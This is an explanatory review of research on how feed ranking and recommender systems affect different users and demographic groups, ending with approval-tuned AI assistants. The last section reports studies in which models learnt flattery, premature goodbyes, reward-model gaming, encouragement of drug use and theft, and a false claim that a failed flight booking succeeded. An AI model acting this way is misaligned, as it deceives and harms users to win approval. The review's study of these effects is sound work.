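Ranking may also change what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn which ones will spread. If they adapt, even readers with a chronological feed will see the result. A ranking could therefore do little to persuade any one reader in the short term and still change what everyone reads. The article is a commentary and offers no new measurements of this effect.

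Experiments that change only some people's feeds are badly suited to detecting effects on how people post, because the audience for each person's posts stays mostly the same. Northwestern University reports that engagement ranking on Bluesky changed participants' beliefs about norms but not how they posted, and this limitation may be one reason why. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta experiment had the same limitation.

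The evidence on supply comes from observing publishers and politicians. Shen (2025) compared the print and online headlines of major US newspapers and found that the online ones were more politically slanted and more emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved towards that of the print ones. A change in the news should have affected both kinds of headline, so the cause was probably specific to online publishing. Facebook's announcement is a plausible cause, though another change in online news at the time could have had the same effect.

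Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite a study by Frimer and colleagues, which found that incivility among US politicians on Twitter had risen by 23%. Frimer's team attributed part of the rise to politicians learning from the approval their uncivil tweets received. That approval depended on people's reactions as well as on the ranking, and the study had no comparison group of politicians whose followers all used chronological feeds.

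## Why does the same feed affect users with different habits and interests differently?

Most of the experiments so far report average effects, which can hide opposite effects on different users and depend on who takes part. Suppose a new ranking lowers a measure of understanding by 0.05 SD for 80% of users and raises it by 0.20 SD for the other 20%. The average change is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0, although the ranking affected everyone. On a platform where the second group makes up 40% of users, the same ranking would raise the average by 0.05 SD. Two sound experiments can therefore produce different results only because they recruited different mixtures of people.

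### More data on heavy users

A recommender system has more data on people who use it often, so it can usually predict their responses better. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) found that in three Amazon datasets, a small group of active users got much better recommendations than everyone else. The survey *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) gives a similar example from online shopping, in which three models all predicted the behaviour of the most active 5% of customers better than that of the other 95%.

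Both comparisons used past data and measured accuracy, so they don't show how much anyone benefited. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) adds that the gap is unsurprising and doesn't by itself make a system unfair, since the system may be giving each person the best recommendations the data allow.

More data may also bring little benefit to someone with ordinary tastes. In the trial of the Freadom reading app, Agrawal and colleagues split children by how much they had used the app beforehand and by whether they had mostly read popular or less popular stories. The table shows how much the engagement score in the personalised section rose when an algorithm replaced the editors' choices. The average score with the editors' choices was 0.28.

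| Group | Increase in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Light users | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Unusual tastes | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Popular tastes | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Heavy users with unusual tastes | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Heavy users with popular tastes | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The algorithm had plenty of data on heavy users with popular tastes, but the editors were already choosing stories that suited them. Personalisation helped the children who would otherwise have had to search for what they liked. The trial included only children with a long reading history, so it provides no evidence about newcomers.

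### Responses that retrain the feed

People who react differently to the same post also give the system different data to learn from. Suppose two people dislike a post, and one has a 5% chance of writing an angry reply while the other always scrolls past. If a reply has a weight of 10 and a like has a weight of 1, the post scores 0.5 for the first person and 0 for the second. Another post that each has a 30% chance of liking scores 0.3 for both, so the first person sees the disliked post first and may enter the loop of arguments that Epstein and colleagues suggested. This is one possible reason X's ranking fitted Democrats' values worse than Republicans'.

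Responses to a single video may change a feed for weeks. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a spring 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system raised the clips' scores for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user once they had received one.

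The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the system had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. When these users responded to the sleep reminder clip, the system began to recommend more celebrity content. The same campaign could leave a person's feed unchanged if they ignored the clip or already saw plenty of celebrities.

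This explanation fits the change in what the system recommended afterwards. But only 18% of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2% of the others, so the effect is surprisingly large for one video of under 30 seconds. Some users may also have looked for the celebrities.

### A month of random posts in India

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested what happens to people with different interests when a platform stops personalising their feeds. The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop to hide its identity, is an Indian service similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. In February 2023, TipTop replaced personalised ranking with random delivery for 2 million randomly chosen users and kept personalised ranking for 6 million others. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi, over the first month. They did not know they were in an experiment.

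For the random group, TipTop's system replaced the numbers representing each user's interests with random ones close to the average for all users, and drew new ones every day. This removed the engagement target along with personalisation, because the system no longer ranked posts by how a real person was likely to respond. Posts in this group's feed had less than half as many views as posts in the usual feed.

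Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, particularly those attacking India's Muslim minority, and used Google's Perspective software to identify them. The table gives averages per user for the month.

| | Personalised | Random | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

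Time on the app also fell by 35%. These averages combine very different effects. Kalra divided users into fifths by how much of their feed had been toxic before the experiment:

| | Fifth with the least toxic feeds | Fifth with the most toxic feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | Rose from 10 to 13 | Fell from 38 to about 19 |
| All posts viewed | No fall | Fell by 23% |
| Toxic posts shared | No significant change | Fell by 34% |

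Random delivery gave everyone something close to the average feed, so people who had seen few toxic posts saw more of them, and people who had seen many saw far fewer.

The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the 27% fall mainly to people with a strong interest in toxic posts using the platform less. The detailed figures suggest that the change in what they saw mattered at least as much. The top fifth viewed 23% fewer posts, which would have cut their views of toxic posts by 23% if the mix had stayed the same. Those views fell by 49% because the proportion of toxic posts in what they saw also fell by about a third.

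Users in the random group shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. The proportion rose from 4.0% to 4.7% on average, an increase of 18%, and rose most in the top fifth. Kalra concludes that people seek out what they like even when the feed stops supplying it. But the proportion could have risen without any growth in their appetite for toxic posts. If someone wants to forward one toxic post a month, cutting the number they see from 38 to 19 will double the proportion they share. Deliberate searching can't explain much of the rise, since posts found by searching made up only 0.004% of shares.

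Some of the most affected users may have moved to other apps. In a survey of 8,387 people, those in the random group who had a strong interest in toxic posts reported spending more time on other video apps. This evidence is weak because the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06) and relies on people's own estimates of their time. The survey found no difference in political attitudes between the random and personalised groups, and it was large enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points.

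Kalra also suggests that users with the least toxic feeds stayed because many of them came to TipTop for greetings, such as "good morning" messages to forward on WhatsApp, which are hard to find on other apps. Political posts are easier to find elsewhere.

### What the results imply for a ban on personalisation

Kalra's results suggest that a blanket rule against personalisation would halve exposure to toxic posts among the people who see the most and slightly increase it among those who see the least. Many people would also find the app less worth using. If the rule applied to only one platform, the people most interested in toxic posts could go elsewhere, so Kalra argues that regulation has to cover several platforms.

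The experiment may not accurately predict the effects of such a rule. A chronological feed or a common list of popular posts might keep more users than random delivery. Use might also fall by less than 35% if every platform had to stop personalising, because people could not move to a personalised rival. TipTop changed the feeds of only 1% of its users, so creators had no reason to change what they made.

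A more targeted policy would make feeds more varied only for people who see many toxic posts. TipTop refused to test this because it wanted to appear politically neutral, so Kalra simulated feeds that mixed random and personalised posts. Toxic sharing among these users fell mainly because they changed what they shared when 60% of posts were random, but mainly because they used the platform less when 80% or more were. The simulation assumes that people's tastes stay fixed, which may not hold over several years.

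### Active and less active newspaper readers

Personalisation can also affect everyone in the same direction but by different amounts. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 34-day test involving about 58,000 subscribers, which began on 30 November 2023 on the mobile front page of Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper. Half the readers saw articles ranked by popularity, recency and past click rates. For the other half, a prediction of each reader's interest made up 20% of the ranking score. Editors chose the top four articles and the pool of eligible articles in both versions.

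The click rate is the share of articles appearing on a reader's screen that the reader opened. An impression is one such appearance.

| Readers | Click rate, common ranking | Click rate, personalised | Change in click rate | Change in impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 61.1% | 67.2% | +10% | −4% |
| Medium activity | 52.7% | 59.4% | +13% | −8% |
| High activity | 44.9% | 54.4% | +21% | −19% |

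The most active readers seem to have gained most in click rate, which can rise because people open more articles or because they scroll past fewer. Multiplying each group's click rate by its impressions gives a rough estimate of clicks, which rose by about 6% for the least active readers and 4% for the middle group, and fell by about 2% for the most active. Personalisation therefore seems to have saved the most active readers some scrolling without leading them to open more articles. Which group benefited most depends on whether the aim is to save readers' time or to get them to read more.

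### How subgroup results can mislead

Holzleitner and colleagues grouped readers by how many articles they clicked on during the test, but personalisation could affect that number. Suppose the high-activity group starts at 30 clicks, and personalisation raises one reader's total from 29 to 31. That reader would count as medium-activity under the common ranking but high-activity under the personalised one, so the high-activity groups under the two rankings would contain different kinds of people.

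Total clicks per reader rose by only about 1%, so probably few people changed groups. But sorting people by clicks limits how much clicks can change within a group, which makes the estimates of 6%, 4% and −2% less reliable. Kalra and Agrawal et al. avoided this problem by sorting people by their behaviour before the experiments.

Testing more groups raises the chance of a false positive. If a ranking has no effect on anyone, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Aftenposten's low-activity and high-activity readers both spent slightly but significantly longer on the articles they opened, while the middle group did not. There is no obvious reason why personalisation would affect both of these groups but not the one between them, so chance is a plausible explanation. The exploratory link between low digital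 literacy and less varied news reading on the German site could also be due to chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the groups in advance, as Kalra did.

People also often conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. The correct test looks at the difference itself, whose standard error is larger than that of either group:

standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

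For Freadom's heavy and light users, the unrounded figures give a difference of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11. The 95% range is about −0.01 to 0.42, which just includes zero. For users with unusual and popular tastes, the difference is 0.29 and the range is about 0.08 to 0.50. Agrawal and colleagues report a larger and more precise difference between heavy and light users, 0.24 with a standard error of 0.08. The evidence that tastes matter is clear by either calculation, but the strength of the evidence that heavy use matters depends on the method.

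Which group gains more can depend on the units. Children who had used Freadom's recommended section in the two weeks before the trial gained 0.79 points, compared with 0.13 for children who had not. As a percentage of what each group would otherwise have scored, however, the gain was 54% for the first group and 87% for the second, whose reading started from a very low level.

Effects are harder to compare between groups when one group is small. Comparing an effect between two equal groups takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall effect with the same precision, and about six times as many if one group makes up only 20% of the sample (1/0.2 + 1/0.8 = 6.25).

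### A search for differences on Nextdoor

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) checked whether hiding offensive content affected some groups of users differently from others. They used two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial covered 100,000 users and filtered offensive content for half of them. The filter applied the same rule to everyone, so the trials tested the effect of seeing less offensive content, not the effect of personalisation.

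The first trial, in 2022, hid comments only after another user had reported them, and cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second, begun in November 2023, used software to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they wrote.

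These null results could reflect opposite effects that cancelled out, for example if regular visitors stayed longer and occasional ones left. Grüning and Katsaros therefore grouped people by how often they had visited, whether they had posted and whether they had seen offensive content in the 30 days before the trial. In the first trial, they tested directly whether the filter's effect differed between groups and found no significant difference on any measure. In the second, they analysed seven groups separately, and none changed how much it visited, read or posted.

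The second trial's analysis covered 13 measures of behaviour in each of seven groups. About four or five of these 91 tests should have been significant by chance, and five were. All five showed small falls in the average toxicity of what people viewed, which a filter on toxic content should produce anyway.

This is good evidence against large differences between groups, but weaker evidence against modest ones. Only 2,828 of the 40,000 people in the second trial's subgroup analysis had seen any offensive content in the previous month, so the filter had little to remove for the other 37,172. The full trial could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.02 SD, but with only 2,828 people the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 0.12 SD. Detecting a difference between the effect on this group and the effect on everyone else would take about 15 times as many people as detecting an overall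 effect of the same size.

The Nextdoor results are also compatible with Kalra's. Only about one in 1,700 posts that people viewed on Nextdoor without the filter was offensive, so removing nearly all the offensive posts barely changed most feeds. On TipTop, about one in 13 posts counted as toxic, partly because Kalra set a much lower threshold on the same software's scale (0.2 instead of 0.7). Random delivery also replaced the whole TipTop feed. Grüning and Katsaros suggest that filtering might matter more for newer Nextdoor members, who have not yet grown used to offensive posts, but they did not compare people by length of membership.

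## Do recommenders and ad systems treat demographic groups and vulnerable users unequally?

Habits and interests vary with age, sex and race, so a system that responds to them can treat demographic groups differently even if it has no data on who belongs to which group. The difference can take several forms. Suppose a website recommends jobs to men and women:

- Accuracy is unequal if the recommendations fit women's interests less well than men's.
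- Exposure is unequal if the site shows women fewer well-paid jobs. Showing one group more harmful material is also unequal exposure.
- Outcomes are unequal if women end up in worse jobs as a result.

A job site could predict everyone's clicks perfectly and still show women fewer well-paid jobs, because women had clicked on fewer of them before. Researchers can measure accuracy from old records and exposure from what a system shows people. Outcomes are much harder to measure because they have to find out what happened to people afterwards.

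### Why minimising average error favours the majority

Developers usually train a recommender to minimise its average error, so a group that supplies most of the data has most of the influence on the result.

Suppose a film service has 90 adult users and 10 children. A certain film appeals to 80% of the adults and 20% of the children, but the model can't tell the two groups apart and has to make one prediction for everybody. If the error for each group is the squared gap between the prediction and the true rate, then:

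average error = 0.9 × (prediction − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (prediction − 0.2)²

| Prediction | Error for adults | Error for children | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 for everyone (lowest average) | 0.004 | 0.292 | 0.032 |
| 0.50 for everyone (equal errors) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.80 for adults, 0.20 for children | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best single prediction is nearly right for adults but badly wrong for children. Making the errors equal for both groups would almost triple the average error. A model that could tell children from adults, perhaps from their viewing history, would avoid this trade-off. Personalisation does some of this, but the system also has fewer examples to learn from when a group is small.

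### Age, gender and unusual tastes

*The Demographics of Cool* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2017) found that several common algorithms were more accurate for the dominant groups of users. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared accuracy by age and gender in two datasets. Accuracy differed between groups, but the larger group did not always get the better recommendations, so group size alone can't explain the gaps.

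*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) reproduced and extended this work. Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, fell steadily in accuracy among older users, and were more accurate for people from countries with more users in the data. Accuracy was also strongly predicted by how much people had used the service and how popular their tastes were, both of which differed between demographic groups. Differences in how common their tastes are may therefore explain part of the gap between men and women. In that case, telling the system each user's gender would do little to close that part of the gap.

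Many algorithms favour popular items, so they tend to serve people with niche tastes worst, even though these people often rate more items than others. Personalisation can still serve them better than showing everyone the same list, as it did for children with unusual tastes on the Freadom reading app.

### Accuracy for children

Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, tested whether children get worse recommendations because adults dominate the data. In old records of film ratings, books and music listening, they hid some of each person's choices and checked whether algorithms could predict them. The table gives results for one standard algorithm. The score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the hidden choices appear nearer the top of the recommended list. Scores can be compared within a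 row but not between rows.

| | Children as a share of users | Children | Main adult group | Older adults | Children, after training on children's data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3.7% | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.197 |
| Books | 3.8% | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Music | 18% | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.033 |

Children got significantly worse film recommendations than the main adult group, but significantly better music recommendations. The difference for books was not significant, though the recommended genres matched past reading less well for children than for adults.

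Ungruh and colleagues attribute the pattern to popularity. Children chose songs that were more popular than those adults chose, but films and books that were less popular, so an algorithm that favours popular items suits them only for music. Children also made up a much larger share of music listeners than of film or book users, which could have improved their music recommendations.

The last column shows that an algorithm trained only on children's data served children worse in all three areas, so leaving out adults' data is not a simple remedy. Adults' data may obscure children's tastes, but the algorithm evidently also learnt something useful about children from it. The film data included only 218 children.

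### Accurate but unsuitable

A recommendation can match a child's tastes and still be unsuitable. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Is Not Enough*, tested eight algorithms on film ratings and on records from MyAnimeList, a site where people log the anime they have watched. The algorithms' recommendations for children were reasonably accurate by the usual measure. Yet on average 42% to 45% of the films they recommended to under-18s, and 32% to 48% of the anime, carried age ratings above the child's age.

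It is less clear how much of this the algorithms caused. About 44% of the films in the catalogue had such ratings, so a random selection would have been about as unsuitable. The children had chosen such films 38% of the time.

Better evidence comes from 174 young MyAnimeList users whose records contained no titles rated above their age. One algorithm, which recommends what similar users liked, gave each of them at least one such title among 25 recommendations. On average, 26% of its recommendations to them were R-rated, meaning for people aged 17 and over. That share can't have come directly from these children's own viewing. It roughly matches the R-rated share of everything users had watched, which was 27%, although R-rated titles made up only 13% of the catalogue.

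These were tests on past data, so no child received the lists. A real service could filter titles by age if it knew its users' ages. Age ratings are also a crude guide to what suits a particular child.

### How a job advert reaches a skewed audience

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that a system can be equally accurate for two groups while recommending different kinds of items to them, which may perpetuate stereotypes. When the items are adverts for jobs or housing, some people may never learn of an opportunity.

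After criticism for letting advertisers exclude people by characteristics such as race, platforms restricted those options for housing, job and credit adverts. But *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) recounts that later audits found Meta's system delivered job and housing adverts unevenly by race and gender, even when the advertiser had asked for a balanced audience.

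The cause lies in the auction that decides which advert each person sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a form of predicted engagement. It is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for an advert open to everyone, and leave quality aside. There are two ways in which the advert could reach men and miss women:

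| | Job advert's value for a man | Best rival's value for the same man | Job advert's value for a woman | Best rival's value for the same woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other advertisers pay more to reach women | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| The system predicts that women will click less | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

In both cases, the job advert wins the auction for the man and loses the auction for the woman. On a real platform, bids and predictions vary from person to person, so the audience would skew towards men but still include some women. Even so, an auction can turn a modest difference in predicted clicks into a much larger difference in who sees the advert.

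In *Algorithmic bias?*, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) found that price affected who saw an advert for careers in science and technology. In their field test, fewer women than men saw the advert, although the advertiser wanted a gender-neutral audience. Younger women cost more to reach because advertisers compete for them, so a system optimised for the cheapest views showed the advert to more men.

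In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues examined predicted relevance and found that Facebook's ad delivery skewed audiences by gender and race. Imana and colleagues credit them with developing the method of running paired adverts to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. If two adverts compete for the same audience at the same time, a general difference in the cost of reaching women applies to both, so it can't easily explain why one reaches more women than the other.

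The two causes call for different remedies. Better predictions would not help if the cause is that women cost more to reach. They might not help if the cause is relevance either, because the predictions could already be accurate. If women on average click less on an advert for lorry drivers, an accurate system will show it to fewer women, and some who would have applied will not see it.

### The 2022 settlement with Meta

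In June 2022, the US government filed a complaint against Meta over housing adverts, along with an agreed settlement. The complaint, summarised in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. The Justice Department called this its first case challenging algorithmic bias under that law. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and denied wrongdoing in the settlement agreement (Justice Department, 2022).

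Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System. This compares each group's share of an advert's views with the group's share of all advert views among the people eligible to see it:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but women receive 60% of the advert's views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring each group's share of the advert's views closer to its share of eligible views. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

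Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of adverts with at least 1,000 views when measured by gender, and for 81% when measured by race. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, confirmed that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024. The Justice Department told the court in a letter that the settlement's term would end on 27 June 2026.

Guidehouse checked figures that Meta supplied, whereas Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying adverts. They ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical adverts, labelling one in each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. They used adverts for other things, such as a hair product and university courses, because the rules require real housing adverts to carry the label. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

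In all 18 tests of race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. These figures somewhat overstate the system's effect, because the researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the adverts' average delivery with the system on. But the change in who saw the adverts doesn't depend on that estimate. Black users' share of the hair product's audience fell from 60–65% to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible share.

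For the same budget, however, adverts with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advert. This is called levelling down, where a gap narrows because the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing.

Imana and colleagues also split the budget equally between four groups (Black men, Black women, white men and white women) and ran a separate campaign for each. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Fairer delivery therefore did not require showing the advert to fewer people.

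The settlement's terms also left gaps. They count views instead of people, so if the eligible audience were half men and half women, an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance. They also give every advert above the minimum size equal weight. In a sample of political adverts from 2024, the largest 19% received 79% of the views, so Meta could in principle have met the 81% target for race by correcting only the smaller adverts, leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers did not find that Meta had done so.

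Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it seemed to have much less effect on them. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its audience was Black, not far below the share without any correction. That test used one advert and three audiences. None of the tests measured whether anyone found a home or a job.

### Teenagers who feel bad about their bodies

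The concern with harmful material is that a system may show some people too much of it. In October 2025, Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* described an internal Meta study. Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed samples of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

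| Share of what teenagers saw | The 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Posts close to eating-disorder content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All the sensitive material studied, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The posts in the first row prominently displayed parts of the body, judged body types or dealt with disordered eating. Instagram did not ban them, and Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that since July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw.

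The association has at least three possible explanations. The posts may make teenagers feel worse. Teenagers who already feel bad may look for such posts or linger on them, and the feed may then supply more. Some other factor, such as an interest in fashion or dieting, may lead to both. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation and that some teenagers might be seeking out the material. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and gives them more harmful content. She said that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. However, a feed also reflects the accounts people follow and the posts they stop to look at.

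People have read too much into Meta's research before. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to an internal slide, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. That percentage covers only girls who had felt bad about their bodies, so if half of all girls had felt that way, it would amount to 16% of all girls. Facebook added a note to its research slides explaining that they recorded participants' own perceptions and that the method could not test causal claims. The newer study improves on this by examining what teenagers actually saw, but it still relies on their own reports of how they felt.

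### Mental-health videos on TikTok

An audit with automated accounts can show what a feed does in response to a known pattern of behaviour. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, set up 30 new TikTok accounts in January 2026. Half began by searching for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, for example with "depression help". For a week, each account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day in one of three ways:

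| Behaviour | Mental-health videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped others | About 45% |
| Watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped mental-health videos and watched others for an extra 25 seconds | 11–13% |

The accounts didn't like, follow or comment on anything, so viewing time alone produced the roughly fourfold difference between the top and bottom rows. An account's searches made little difference to the total but affected the mix. Among the accounts that watched mental-health videos for longer, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress got the reverse. Every type of account got some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide or self-harm.

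Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on recommendations, because even the accounts that skipped mental-health videos kept getting them. But every account in the audit had made such a search, so there is no way to tell whether 11–13% is more than a new TikTok user would get without searching.

The accounts that searched for help and then watched for longer did so on every mental-health video, including harmful ones. A person looking for help might skip the harmful videos and get a better feed. The software that labelled videos as harmful or supportive was only moderately accurate, and each combination of search and behaviour had five accounts.

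The audit shows how part of the Instagram gap could arise. If some teenagers pause longer on posts about bodies, a feed that responds to viewing time could turn that difference into a much larger difference in what they see. A pause, like other engagement, needn't mean that the teenager wants more. To separate the feed's effect from what teenagers seek, researchers could randomly assign some of them to a feed that ignores viewing time on such posts, then compare what the two groups see and how they feel.

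Registering an account with a younger age may not reduce exposure to harmful content much. Jamie and colleagues cite two audits of this. In one, by Xue and colleagues, TikTok showed harmful content to accounts registered as under 18 at nearly the same rate as to adult accounts. In the other, by Eltaher and colleagues, minors sometimes saw more of it than adults.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its platforms had harmed and addicted children (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). The agreed changes include a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers and the option of a chronological feed, according to former Meta director Stonelake (2026, *Statement on Meta’s Landmark Settlement with the US Government*). Meta has consistently disputed that its design harms children, and the settlement doesn't decide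 whether it does.

### What equal accuracy costs

In the invented film example, making errors equal for adults and children nearly tripled the average error. Measured losses in accuracy have been much smaller. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) added two penalties to a film recommender's training, one for uneven treatment within groups of users and one for misalignment between groups, and tested 100 combinations of penalty strengths. Accuracy was highest, with an nDCG of 0.344, when the penalties were almost zero. Strong penalties lowered it by about 5% to 10%, to between 0.31 and 0.33.

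This is only a rough guide to how much accuracy would be lost by making it equal across users. The test covers one algorithm and one small set of film ratings, and the method aims to match accuracy to what users contribute, not to make it equal for everyone. For comparison, the film recommendations for children in Ungruh and colleagues' test scored 9% lower than those for the main adult group. If the only aim were a high average, it would not be worth lowering everyone's accuracy by 5% to close a gap of that size for 4% of users. People who favour doing so have to argue that a loss matters more when it falls on a group the system already serves badly.

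The trade-offs in closing the gap also depend on its cause. When a model can't distinguish two groups, better information about users can help one group without hurting the other. When a group has supplied too little data, collecting more from its members may help, while a separate model for them can make results worse, as it did for children. If one group's choices are harder to predict, the only way to equalise accuracy may be to serve the other group worse.

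Equal averages can also hide large differences within a group. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) reports that recommendations can be very fair between groups and very unfair between individuals. For example, two groups of the same size both average 0.3 if everyone in the first has a score of 0.3, while half of the second has 0.6 and the other half has 0. The users with a score of 0, a quarter of the total, get recommendations that are useless to them.

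## Do AI assistants tuned to user approval have similar effects?

A feed can only show people what somebody has already made, while an AI assistant such as ChatGPT produces the framing itself because it writes its answer when the user asks. For example, a feed can show a reader who distrusts the council an article blaming it for a flood only if a journalist has written one. An assistant can write that account for any reader who seems to want it, and write a different one for their neighbour.

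This also makes the effect harder to study. Two people who ask about the flood each get a unique answer, so researchers can't count shared articles and have to compare what the answers contain.

### Training on approval

Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score includes a prediction of how users will react, training favours responses that users are predicted to react well to, much as a feed favours posts that users are predicted to engage with.

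Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a response from Meta's chatbot. They then used its predictions to train the chatbot, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
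|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users put hearts on only about one message in 1,000, so a 28% rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. They often give hearts to friendly farewells, so the chatbot learnt to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and before the user had finished. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so the training did little to reward accuracy.

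Rewarding an AI for continued use should make conversations less likely to end early. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes to help select training examples. In week-long randomised tests, seven of eight new versions increased use. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people chatted and 19.4% in how much active users chatted. The tests did not measure whether the conversations benefited users.

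The eighth version shows that the method can fail even to increase engagement. The scoring model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons drawn from user conversations, but active users chatted 2.9% less on average. The new version had learnt to score well rather than to please users.

In both projects, Meta trained one model on many people's reactions, whereas a feed makes a separate prediction for each viewer. Software usually personalises an assistant later, by adding the user's earlier conversations, stored memories or a profile to the request. Approval training can therefore produce an assistant that flatters everybody alike, and an assistant can be personalised without training on its users' approval. But a single model can also learn to treat different kinds of user differently.

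### A model that misbehaves with 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learnt it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political views. When a flight-booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and rated the answer well.

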